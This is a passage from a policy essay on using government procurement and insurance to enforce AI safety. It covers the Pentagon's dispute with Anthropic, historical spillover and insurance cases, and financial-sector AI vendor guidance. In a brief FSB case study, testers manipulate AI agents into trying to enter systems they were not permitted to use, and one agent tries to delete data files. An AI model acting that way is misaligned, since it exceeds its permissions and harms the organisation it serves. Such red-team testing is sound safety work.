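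Defenders of procurement reply that it is an existing checkpoint. David Rubenstein, a law professor at Washburn University, argued in *Acquiring Ethical AI* (2021) that governments can use purchasing to make the AI they buy more accountable and to influence the wider market. A legislature may take years to create a new authority, whereas GSA went from a first draft to a clause in force in under eight months. The buyer also knows where a system will operate and who will use it. A regulator that approves a chatbot for general use may not notice that it gives bad advice about one state's benefit rules.

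An independent authority could face some of the same problems. It would need scarce experts and enough money to keep them, and Hadfield and Clark's example of the underfunded US aviation regulator shows that independence alone is not enough. It might also be too cautious, because people would blame it for approving a harmful system but seldom notice the benefits of one it had blocked.

Governments could have an expert body set minimum requirements and test models against them, while buyers add conditions for their own use and enforce both through the contract. This would meet most of Sanchez-Graells's objections only if buyers could not waive the minimum requirements. CAISI could supply the expertise, but it would need authority over purchases, which its agreement with GSA does not give it.

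### How much government money matters to developers

Government contracts are small compared with a frontier developer's sales. In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year on average. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it put its annual revenue at $14 billion, based on its rate of sales at the time. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about 0.7% of that.

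Civilian agencies were paying even less. Until the end of October 2026, Anthropic offered them Claude for $1 per user. Two million users at that price would have brought in $2 million. Google was charging $0.47 per agency for Gemini. Companies may accept such low prices because they expect agencies to pay more later, or because federal use reassures other buyers. For now, though, an agency that threatened to cancel would put very little of a company's income at risk.

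This could change as agencies use more AI and pay for it by volume. Under the agreement that GSA announced on 27 October, agencies get a 40% discount on Claude and pay only for what they use, with no minimum purchase. OpenAI had moved to a similar arrangement a month earlier. An agency that spends more can withdraw more money from a supplier, but withdrawing will also disrupt its work more if it has built that work around one model.

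In February 2026, Anthropic refused new terms for its Pentagon contract. It could afford to lose the contract, but the Pentagon's response went far beyond ending it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024 in connection with military operations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

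Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the appeal court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

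According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. They took these actions on 27 February and 3 March. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

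The Pentagon held that the military, within the law, decides how to use its tools. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the exclusion, pointed to Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode created serious doubt about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

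In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology can put an operation at risk without intending sabotage. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and a commander planning a mission does need to know that the software will work.

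Amodei argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Anthropic had also stated its limits openly in a contract, and it told the court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" to disable Claude. According to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the company claimed in its California lawsuit that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration.

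The words "any lawful use" mattered because surveillance can be lawful and still alarm people. Legislators wrote much of the existing law before AI could read and connect millions of people's records cheaply. A company that thinks the law is out of date may want a stricter limit in its contract. The Pentagon objected that every supplier could then make up its own rules, and that officers would have to learn a different set for each product.

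### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One law, section 3252 of the military code, concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges to exclusions under that act.

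The California court temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March, according to Anthropic's court brief (2026). The court set the designation aside on 27 August. It wrote of the government's evidence, "The record is slim."

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

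Judge Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The absence of a kill switch was not decisive either, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using an old one. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

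Judge Henderson dissented. She concluded that the law covers only deliberate subversion and deception, because it lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to apply to a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions it has stated in advance. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

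The rulings do not contradict each other. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of section 3252, but held that this reading did not govern the broader 2018 law. The defeat in Washington matters more for Anthropic's military sales, because the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its systems, and the one under the 2018 law remains in force. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering its options, which include asking a larger group of D.C. Circuit judges or the Supreme Court to hear the case.

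Civilian agencies still buy Claude despite the exclusion. GSA expanded its agreement a month after the D.C. Circuit ruled, and Wilkinson reports that Anthropic's relations with officials outside the Pentagon appear solid. Federal agencies can therefore get a discount on a product that the military has excluded as a security risk. The law allows this because the designation concerns the Pentagon's own supply chain, but the discount makes it harder to believe that the administration as a whole considers Claude dangerous.

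### A buyer that wants fewer limits

The Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought elsewhere, as is ordinary when it dislikes a supplier's terms. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that it used a rarely used security law instead. This greatly raised the cost to Anthropic of refusing the Pentagon's demands. If customers that also sold to the Pentagon provided, say, 10% of Anthropic's $14 billion in revenue, banning them from all business with Anthropic would put $1.4 billion a year at stake. That is 14 times the most the Pentagon agreement could have paid in an average year.

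The Justice Department later described the ban much more narrowly. It said in court that the section 3252 designation did not stop defence contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Cautious contractors may still avoid Claude. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

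The Pentagon's condition did not make Anthropic drop its limits, but it may have more effect on other developers. A developer deciding whether to put similar limits in its contracts now knows that the Pentagon can treat them as a security risk and that at least one appeals court will uphold that decision. A smaller company that depended on military sales would find it much harder to refuse than Anthropic did.

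The case also gives some reason to doubt that public buyers will make safety standards bind, because they can use contracts to loosen a supplier's restrictions as well as to preserve them. GSA wants suppliers to tell it within a week if they weaken their guardrails, while the Pentagon excluded a supplier that would not remove some of its restrictions. The argument from accountability gives the Pentagon a good reason to choose a supplier that accepts its terms. It applies equally to the limits themselves, which Congress could write into law so that they don't depend on a company's usage policy or the current Secretary's views.

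## When one buyer's requirement spreads through a market

A safety requirement in a government contract binds only the suppliers that accept the contract. Sometimes a supplier then sells the safer product to all its customers, or its competitors start offering one too. This is called spillover, meaning compliance by firms or in markets that the requirement does not directly cover. A government that wants safer AI for the whole population needs spillover because its contracts provide so little of frontier developers' revenue.

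### Why a requirement might spread

Making two versions of a product can cost more than making one. Suppose a government will buy only cars with padded dashboards. A carmaker could build those cars on a separate line for $5 million a year, or pad the dashboards of all one million of its cars at $4 each, for $4 million. Padding them all costs less, so it will do that. If padding cost $10 a car, the carmaker would keep the separate line, and private drivers would gain nothing from the government's rule.

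A requirement can also lead suppliers to learn skills that other buyers then use. Architects may not learn to design energy-saving buildings until clients ask for them, and clients may not ask until they can find a trained architect. A government can give architects a reason to learn by ordering a few such buildings. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, cite a similar finding by the economist Kenneth Corts. Where governments bought vehicles that run on either petrol or ethanol, more local filling stations began to sell ethanol.

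Finally, other buyers may copy the requirement. A small company or town often lacks the expertise to write a good one but can copy an existing one for free.

Government buying can also work against the private market. Simcoe and Toffel point out that it may raise prices if suppliers cannot expand, and that private buyers may decide the government is already doing enough. A pass mark can even lower quality if suppliers that would have exceeded it aim only to pass.

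### Safety standards for government cars

In August 1964 the US Congress passed *Public Law 88-515* (1964), which barred the federal government from buying passenger vehicles without the safety devices that the General Services Administration (GSA) required. GSA's list, the Federal Supply Service's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965), came out on 30 June 1965 and took effect on 28 September 1966. It included padded dashboards, seat belt anchors, and steering columns designed to reduce injuries to the driver's chest in a crash.

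Carmakers already knew how to build many of the features on GSA's list. Ford had advertised a car with many safety features in 1956, according to a history by the Federal Highway Administration. In autumn 1965, a year before GSA's rule applied, the main US manufacturers began selling 1966 models with several of the listed features as standard for private buyers too, including padded dashboards, outside mirrors and reversing lights.

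Carmakers may have added the features mainly in the hope of avoiding a national safety law, rather than because GSA's requirement spread through the market. The Senate held hearings on car safety in 1965, and in November Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, his attack on the industry. President Johnson signed a national car safety law on 9 September 1966, 19 days before GSA's standard took effect. According to the University of Delaware Library, the law was much stricter than his administration's first bill.

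GSA's purchases alone gave manufacturers little reason to do so. Walberg (1968) reported in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet that only one manufacturer had bid to supply 3,177 government sedans. By law GSA could pay no more than $1,500 for each, and it was considering compact cars, perhaps even foreign ones. Americans were buying more than nine million new cars a year, so the order was about one car in 3,000.

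The standard's more lasting effect was probably on the law. Congress told regulators to base the first national standards on existing ones, and the regulators drew partly on GSA's. They issued 20 standards on 31 January 1967, less than five months after Johnson signed the Act and much sooner than if they had started from nothing.

### Green buildings in California

Simcoe, of Boston University, and Toffel, of Harvard Business School, had better data for separating spillover from other causes. They studied Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED), a voluntary certification scheme for green buildings. Developers earn points for features such as bike racks or energy-saving design, and more points bring a higher grade. In the 2000s, some California cities began requiring certification for new municipal buildings. Simcoe and Toffel asked whether private developers in those cities,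 to whom the rules did not apply, then used LEED more.

Cities that adopt such a rule tend to be larger, richer and greener, so comparing them directly with other cities would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel used data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008 to match 26 that had adopted a rule with 180 that had not. They matched the cities on population and on the share of registered vehicles that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment. They excluded cities that also regulated private buildings.

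For each year a city had a rule in place, private developers there registered 2.1 more buildings for LEED than developers in the matched cities did, which Simcoe and Toffel describe as a 30% increase. The number of building professionals who passed the LEED exam rose by 22%. Private registrations also rose by 12% in neighbouring cities that had no rule.

They then tried to find out why. If the rules worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger where more residents cared about the environment. If the rules worked by lowering suppliers' prices, the effect should have been larger in small cities with little competition. It was not larger in either case. The best remaining explanation was that architects and developers had been waiting for each other.

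To test this, Simcoe and Toffel looked at rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away, which should affect local developers only by increasing the number of trained professionals working in the area. They found that more professionals led to more private registrations. In a separate test, each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals. Such a deadlock requires both effects, but their existence does not prove that there was one.

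The evidence has weaknesses. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after a rule took effect, the increase in the adopting cities was no longer statistically significant, but the increase in neighbouring cities was. Professionals in those neighbouring cities had also begun to qualify at a faster rate before the rules began, perhaps because they had heard the rules were coming. The study counted registrations and did not measure whether the buildings used less energy.

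Conditions for spillover were also unusually good. Government accounted for about a quarter of US spending on building maintenance and repair. The extra design and paperwork cost around $30,000 for a typical project, and certified buildings rented for 3–5% more. LEED was still new enough that a few large customers could make a difference. Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting the same result where government buys little, private buyers gain little, or the technology is mature.

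### A networking standard that agencies bought and did not use

In the 1980s, computers from different manufacturers often could not exchange data. International standards bodies had designed common rules for doing so, called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). In 1988 the US government adopted a purchasing standard based on OSI, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP). From August 1990, federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought new network products or made major upgrades.

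The government was one of the world's largest computer buyers, and major manufacturers had promised to support OSI, but hardly anyone used OSI. TCP/IP, the set of rules the internet still uses, won out. In 1995 the government revised its standard so that agencies could choose TCP/IP.

TCP/IP had a long head start. The Defense Department had paid to develop it and moved its own research network to it in January 1983. Later that year, the University of California, Berkeley included it in a version of the Unix operating system that many universities ran. Engineers could read the TCP/IP specifications for free but had to buy the OSI documents. OSI products also arrived late, and many were expensive and hard to use.

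A network becomes more valuable as more people join it. An agency that switched to OSI would have had few others to connect to, while one that used TCP/IP could reach thousands of universities and laboratories. Agencies could get waivers from GOSIP. The rule covered purchases but did little about use, so some agencies bought OSI software to comply and then ran TCP/IP. An agency today could likewise buy an AI system with a required monitoring tool and never turn the tool on.

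The government's earlier choices also worked against its later purchasing rule, which could not undo the spread of TCP/IP. The Defense Department had chosen TCP/IP early, and that choice spread to the rest of the market with help from the National Science Foundation, which built its national research network on the same protocols.

### How card networks bind shops

Some private organisations have far more leverage than a government buyer. In December 2004, Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks published the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) to prevent the theft of card data. Its 12 main requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and limiting which employees can see them.

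Normally, a shop has a contract with the bank that processes its card payments, and only the bank has a contract with Visa. If the shop breaks the standard, Visa can fine the bank, which can recover the fine from the shop or stop processing its payments.

Few shops can survive without taking cards, so their outside option is very poor. Suppose a shop makes $500,000 a year in profit from card sales and would have to spend $20,000 a year on security to meet the standard. By the earlier inequality, it should comply if ignoring the standard carries more than a 4% chance of losing those sales.

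Card networks check large merchants more carefully than small ones. An outside assessor typically inspects a merchant with more than six million transactions a year on one network, while most small shops assess themselves by questionnaire. Visa began fining the banks of large US merchants that had not shown they complied, and offered money to banks whose merchants had. The share of the largest merchants that had shown compliance rose from roughly one in eight in 2006 to more than three quarters by the end of 2007.

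Many companies then let their security slip between annual assessments. Verizon, which sells these assessments, checked organisations partway through the year and found that 55% met every requirement in 2016, 28% in 2019 and 43% in 2020. These organisations were Verizon's customers, so the figures may not represent all merchants.

A certificate also does not guarantee security. In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target, which had passed its assessment that September. Verizon has reported that none of the breached companies it investigated was fully compliant at the time. This suggests that the requirements are useful, but only weakly, because investigators who know that thieves got in will look hard for a broken rule and, with so many detailed rules, will usually find one. A fair test would require examining similar companies that had not been breached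 just as closely.

Many merchants found it easier to stop storing card numbers than to protect them, so they left the job to specialist payment companies. This almost certainly helped, because a thief who breaks into such a merchant's records finds no card numbers there. In 2009 Nevada passed a law requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with the standard.

### Cyber Essentials

The British government launched Cyber Essentials, a cybersecurity certificate, in June 2014. From October that year it required the certificate for central government contracts that involved personal data or certain IT services. The scheme covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defences against malware, and prompt software updates. An assessor reviews a company's answers to a set of questions for the basic certificate, and also tests the company's systems for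 the higher one, Cyber Essentials Plus.

Some private buyers copied the requirement. St. James's Place, a wealth management company, required the financial advice firms in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. But most businesses had no customer that required it. In government surveys in the mid-2020s, around ten years after the scheme began, only about 3% of British businesses reported having a Cyber Essentials certificate.

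A comparison with PCI DSS helps explain the low uptake. Almost every shop needs to accept cards, but most companies never bid for a central government contract, so the government had nothing to withhold from them. It could only offer them better security and perhaps a selling point.

The scheme may still protect those that join. The government reports that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims than those without them. But companies choose whether to get certified, and careful companies are more likely to do so and might have made fewer claims anyway. To find out how much the controls contribute, researchers would need to compare companies that are similar in size, business and past security, or follow the same companies before and after a customer required them to certify.

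### What banks and large companies ask of AI vendors

Banks have good reason to question AI vendors, because supervisors hold a bank accountable for its decisions even when a vendor's system made them. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) describes what some large international banks now do.

These banks ask vendors to fill in a standard disclosure, often called an AI card, with more detail for riskier uses. If a vendor leaves gaps, the bank may do its own testing, look for an outside attestation or ask for an indemnity. Contracts cover matters such as data retention, cybersecurity and notice of changes. Staff also read vendors' release notes, because a supplier can add an AI feature to software that the bank approved years ago.

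Technology companies also make demands of their suppliers. In 2024, Microsoft added AI to its security and privacy rules for suppliers and asked for ISO/IEC 42001 certification for some sensitive uses.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, published its final report on 15 October 2026, with 12 voluntary practices, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). Four cover how a financial institution governs AI as a whole, and eight cover how it chooses, tests and uses particular systems. In one case study, a large life insurer tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Testers manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

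The last of the 12 practices covers outside suppliers. In the June version, banks should investigate an AI provider before buying and write rights of access, audit and termination into the contract. The FSB suggested certificates such as ISO/IEC 42001 as one source of assurance, but acknowledged that certificates and developers' published descriptions of their models generally don't address risks specific to finance.

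The FSB cannot make anyone follow these practices, which it says are not an international standard, but national supervisors could. Skadden, a law firm that advises financial companies, expects the practices to influence how supervisors work (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). A supervisor who finds weak controls can order a bank to fix them, and the bank can then demand better evidence from its vendor. The vendor may have to ask for that evidence from the frontier developer whose model it uses.

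Requirements can weaken at each stage. If supervisors insist on a particular test 80% of the time, and banks and then vendors each pass the demand on 80% of the time, it will reach the developer in only about half of cases. The CAO found a similar weakness in IFC's lending through other banks, where the standards had to pass through two contracts.

If a bank cannot get enough information about an AI system, the FSB's draft suggests extra testing, closer human supervision or limiting the system to low-risk work, and declining to use it if none of these is enough. This is sensible for the bank, but it may let a secretive developer keep the sale. The draft's advice on backup plans could put more pressure on the developer, because a bank that has arranged a second supplier, or can do the work by hand, can more credibly threaten to leave.

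The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Response to Consultation* asks for more specific evidence. The company publishes its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, so it would benefit from more demand for assessments, but it gives a useful example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent should be able to use only approved payment tools, up to a set limit, and someone should try to make it break those rules. The company argues that assessing the underlying model alone cannot show whether this system is under control. It wants a written decision that identifies the exact system tested and the changes that would require a new assessment.

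Evidence this specific helps the bank but is of little use to other buyers. A hospital can learn almost nothing about its own agent from a test showing that one bank's agent cannot exceed its refund limit, even if both use the same model. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models, although some would help.

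### Whether AI requirements will spread

An AI developer can often make a second version of its service by changing settings, whereas a carmaker needs new tools and parts to make a second version of a dashboard. Suppose an agency wants a model to refuse almost all requests about hacking. Maintaining a separate configuration might cost the developer $200,000 a year, while applying the same limits to every customer might lose it $20 million in sales to security professionals. The developer would then apply the limits only to the agency's version.

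Developers already make separate models for particular customers. Anthropic has offered national security customers Claude models designed to refuse less often when working with classified material. An advantage of easy separation is that a developer can relax its limits for the military without relaxing them for the public. Some of the final GSA clause's requirements, such as its rules on handling government data, should be just as easy to confine to government customers.

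Tests of the underlying model are harder to confine to one buyer. If government and private customers use the same model, a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon provides information about both versions. The developer pays for the test once, however many customers it has. But private customers benefit only if the developer acts on the result for everyone. The developer could add a filter to the government's version alone. If the result stays secret, other buyers won't know to ask for one.

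Security for a model's weights might also spread, because protecting the government's copy does little good if a thief can steal the same weights from a less secure commercial server. Government services often run in separate data centres, so a buyer would have to write the requirement to cover every copy. Company-wide certificates need similar care, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the activities it lists, and a developer could leave out its consumer products.

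Requirements seem more likely to spread through skills. Federal contracts could fund the first large market for independent AI testing, and the testers could then work for banks, insurers and hospitals, much as California's newly accredited architects worked for private developers. Buyers can also copy the wording of GSA's clause or a bank's disclosure form for free. The GSA clause is too new for anyone to measure whether other buyers have copied it.

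The conditions that Simcoe and Toffel identified are only partly present for AI. Standards are still new, so an early buyer can still influence them, but governments account for a small part of sales. How much private buyers gain also varies greatly between requirements. A company that buys a more accurate chatbot gets fewer complaints from its customers, so it has a reason to copy a government's accuracy test. It gains much less from a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon, because the refusal mostly protects strangers. Few private buyers will pay more for such a model unless a supervisor or an insurer makes them.

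## What insurers have enforced in other industries

In return for a premium, a liability insurer compensates people harmed by the company it insures, up to a limit. The insurer can therefore lose money when the company harms people who never bought anything from it. That could give the insurer a reason to insist on precautions that customers would not pay for.

### How an insurer can act as a regulator

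An insurer can inspect a client before selling a policy and keep inspecting afterwards. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to check how a client has built its landfill, according to the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. An insurer can also charge careful clients less, require particular precautions, or decline to sell. If a client lied on its application or broke the terms of the policy, the insurer can refuse to pay a claim.

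Insurers also pay for research and help write standards. US car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash tests have influenced car design for decades, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags.

Refusing cover is the strongest of these measures when a client cannot operate without insurance. Most people cannot get a mortgage on an uninsured house, and most US states do not let people drive an uninsured car. Where nobody requires insurance, a client that dislikes an insurer's terms can go without it.

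### A discount for sprinklers

Suppose a warehouse owner is fully insured against a $1 million fire, which has a 2% chance of happening each year. Sprinklers would cost $5,000 a year and halve that chance, saving an expected $10,000 a year in fire losses. But the insurer would receive the saving, so the owner has no financial reason to install them, a problem known as moral hazard.

A $7,000 discount for sprinklers makes them worthwhile for both the owner and the insurer. The owner spends $5,000 to save $7,000, and the insurer gives up $7,000 to save $10,000, so together they are $5,000 better off.

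If the insurer cannot check whether the sprinklers exist, an owner who falsely claims to have them keeps the whole $7,000, while an owner who installs them gains only $2,000. An insurer that expects owners to lie will stop offering the discount, and nobody will install sprinklers.

An inspection makes the deal workable again if it costs less than the $5,000 the two sides stand to gain. For a shop with a tenth as much to lose, the same inspection could easily cost more than the sprinklers save, which is one reason insurers give more attention to large clients.

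The insurer could instead wait for a fire and refuse to pay an owner who lied. If investigators always found out, a liar would face a 2% chance of losing $1 million, or $20,000 on average. Investigators would need to catch only a little more than one liar in four to make honesty the better choice. That is easy with sprinklers, because investigators can look for the pipes, but much harder with a precaution that leaves no trace.

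Better monitoring seems to change behaviour. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer still.

### The argument over insurance as regulation

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), US law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known case for insurance as regulation. They argued that private insurers sometimes know more than governments about how to prevent harm and have better incentives to act on that knowledge. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, think Ben-Shahar and Logue expect too much of insurance. The two sides disagree about what insurers know, whether they profit from safety, whether their efforts to prevent harm outweigh moral hazard, and whether fewer claims mean less harm.

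Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that insurers see thousands of claims, while a court sees only the evidence the parties bring and an agency may inspect only a small sample of companies. Insurers also have a reason to judge risks accurately, because they lose money when they misjudge them. These advantages help most with familiar risks. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers had not thought to price terrorism and usually covered it at no extra charge. The attacks, which the government had not foreseen either, cost them $32.5 billion.

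Insurers can profit from safety because lower risk lets them win customers with cheaper policies, and preventing an accident after they sell a policy saves them a claim. But Abraham and Schwarcz argue that competitors can take much of the benefit. If an insurer spends $1 million teaching its clients to prevent fires, a rival that spent nothing can offer those safer clients a lower premium the next year. *The Dark Side of Insurance* goes further and argues that insurers may want to keep long-term risks high, since without risk nobody would need insurance. Other scholars dispute this.

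The sceptics' main objection is moral hazard, which means that insured companies take less care. Suppose a company would cause $100,000 of harm a year without insurance. Being insured raises the figure to $130,000, and the insurer's inspections then bring it down to $110,000. The public is still worse off than if the company had no insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz think most of what insurers do is limit harm that insurance itself causes.

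But a company without insurance may already be careless. If it has $10 million in assets and could cause $100 million of harm, it has little reason to worry about the other $90 million, because it could never pay. An insurer that covers the full amount does have to worry about it. Insurers can also benefit when one client's precautions protect others, a benefit the client would ignore. For example, a fireproof house protects its neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street saves money on their claims too (Trout 2026, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*). Trout, who also wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance.

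Fewer claims also don't necessarily mean less harm. A liability insurer saves money when its client avoids an accident, but also when the client's lawyers defeat the victim's claim. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination suits have mostly taught them how to avoid being sued, according to research that Trout cites. If clients aren't liable for the harm they do to others, their insurer loses little from it, which is why Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group on frontier AI that insurance probably would not work alone.

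Some of the best evidence comes from petrol stations, whose underground tanks can leak into drinking water. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that leaks fell by more than 20% after a US state closed a public fund that paid for clean-ups, leaving station owners to buy private insurance priced by risk. The study compared private insurance with a public fund that did little to reward care, so it does not show that insured stations leaked less than uninsured ones would have. The law also required owners to prove that they could pay for a clean-up. Trout found studies of frequent, minor pollution in which insurance had little benefit or made matters worse.

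### Boiler inspection

Steam boilers powered nineteenth-century factories and often exploded. In 1866, businessmen and engineers in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. The company would insure a boiler only after its inspectors had checked it for corrosion, cracked plates and stuck safety valves, and they returned regularly afterwards. The company spent much of its premium income on these inspections.

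Boilers suited this method well because an inspector could find many of the common faults in a short visit, and the repair usually cost far less than an explosion. The owner also stood to lose a factory, so even an insured owner had some reason to follow the inspector's advice.

But nobody had to buy the insurance. In 1905, nearly 40 years after the Hartford company began its work, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts responded with compulsory boiler rules. Other states wrote different ones, so the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a common code in 1915, which states and cities gradually made law. Many now let a qualified insurance inspector carry out the inspection the law requires.

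Insurers developed much of the expertise, and the law extended it to owners who would not have paid for it. Laws alone had a mixed record. Congress had required inspections of steamboat boilers since 1838 and strengthened the rules in 1852. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, which could legally carry 376 people, was heading up the Mississippi with around 2,000 aboard when its boilers exploded, killing more than 1,100.

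### Fire insurance and building codes

Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, made his cotton mill safer from fire and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused because it charged safe and unsafe mills the same rate. In 1835 Allen and other owners set up a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. It and similar mutuals inspected members' mills and later made sprinklers a normal requirement. Every fire cost the members money, so they had good reason to exclude careless owners.

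Fire insurers also wrote standards for buildings they did not insure. In 1896 they helped found the National Fire Protection Association, whose model codes cover matters such as wiring, exits and sprinklers. They also paid to have electrical equipment tested and certified, because it had become a new cause of fires.

A model building code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it. CSIS explains that insurers encourage adoption by grading how strictly each community enforces its code and factoring the grade into premiums. Homeowners in a badly graded town may pay more, which gives its officials a reason to hire competent inspectors.

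CSIS also writes that fire codes are enforced mainly because owners who ignore them cannot get insurance, which probably gives insurers too much credit. A builder may sell a house before anyone insures it for the long term, and by then the wiring is behind the walls. A city inspector can stop the work while the walls are still open, and can refuse to let anyone move in. Fire departments can also close a dangerous building whether or not it is insured.

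Insurers did much of the research and drafting, which cities could not easily have done because they had few engineers to test sprinklers. But insurers had no authority over owners who were willing to go without insurance, so they relied on cities to make the results compulsory.

### Nuclear power

American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants without insurance, and insurers would not cover a major accident. Congress resolved this with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry insurance, directed accident claims to them instead of their suppliers, and limited total liability. The government covered some losses above the private insurance.

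Insurers pooled their money to provide the cover, through what is now American Nuclear Insurers. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those it considers riskier. Its surcharges tend to match the judgements of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which suggests that the inspectors can tell good plants from bad.

The insurers also judged the overall risk well with very little data. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 government report had estimated one in 20,000 years. With 70 reactors running, the insurers' figure implied an accident about every six years, and the government's implied one every 286 years. A later review of actual incidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

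In 1975 Congress made nuclear plant operators share the cost of one another's accidents. If damage exceeds the first layer of insurance, now about $500 million, every operator must contribute up to roughly $166 million for each of its reactors. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.7 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant.

That should have given operators a strong reason to check on one another, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that they created no effective body to do so until a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each plant and give it a confidential rating. In 1980 operators also founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires members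 to belong to INPO and considers its ratings when setting premiums. A poor rating costs a company money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of peers.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how this system depended on the government regulator. INPO's peer inspectors had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote to the owner's board criticising senior management, and the company's top executives soon left.

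Serious safety incidents at US plants have since fallen by more than 90%, which Trout says is "in no small part thanks to insurers". It is hard to establish how much of the fall insurers caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and keeps its own inspectors at every plant. All the reactors came under the NRC, INPO and the insurers together, so there are no reactors under only one of them to compare.

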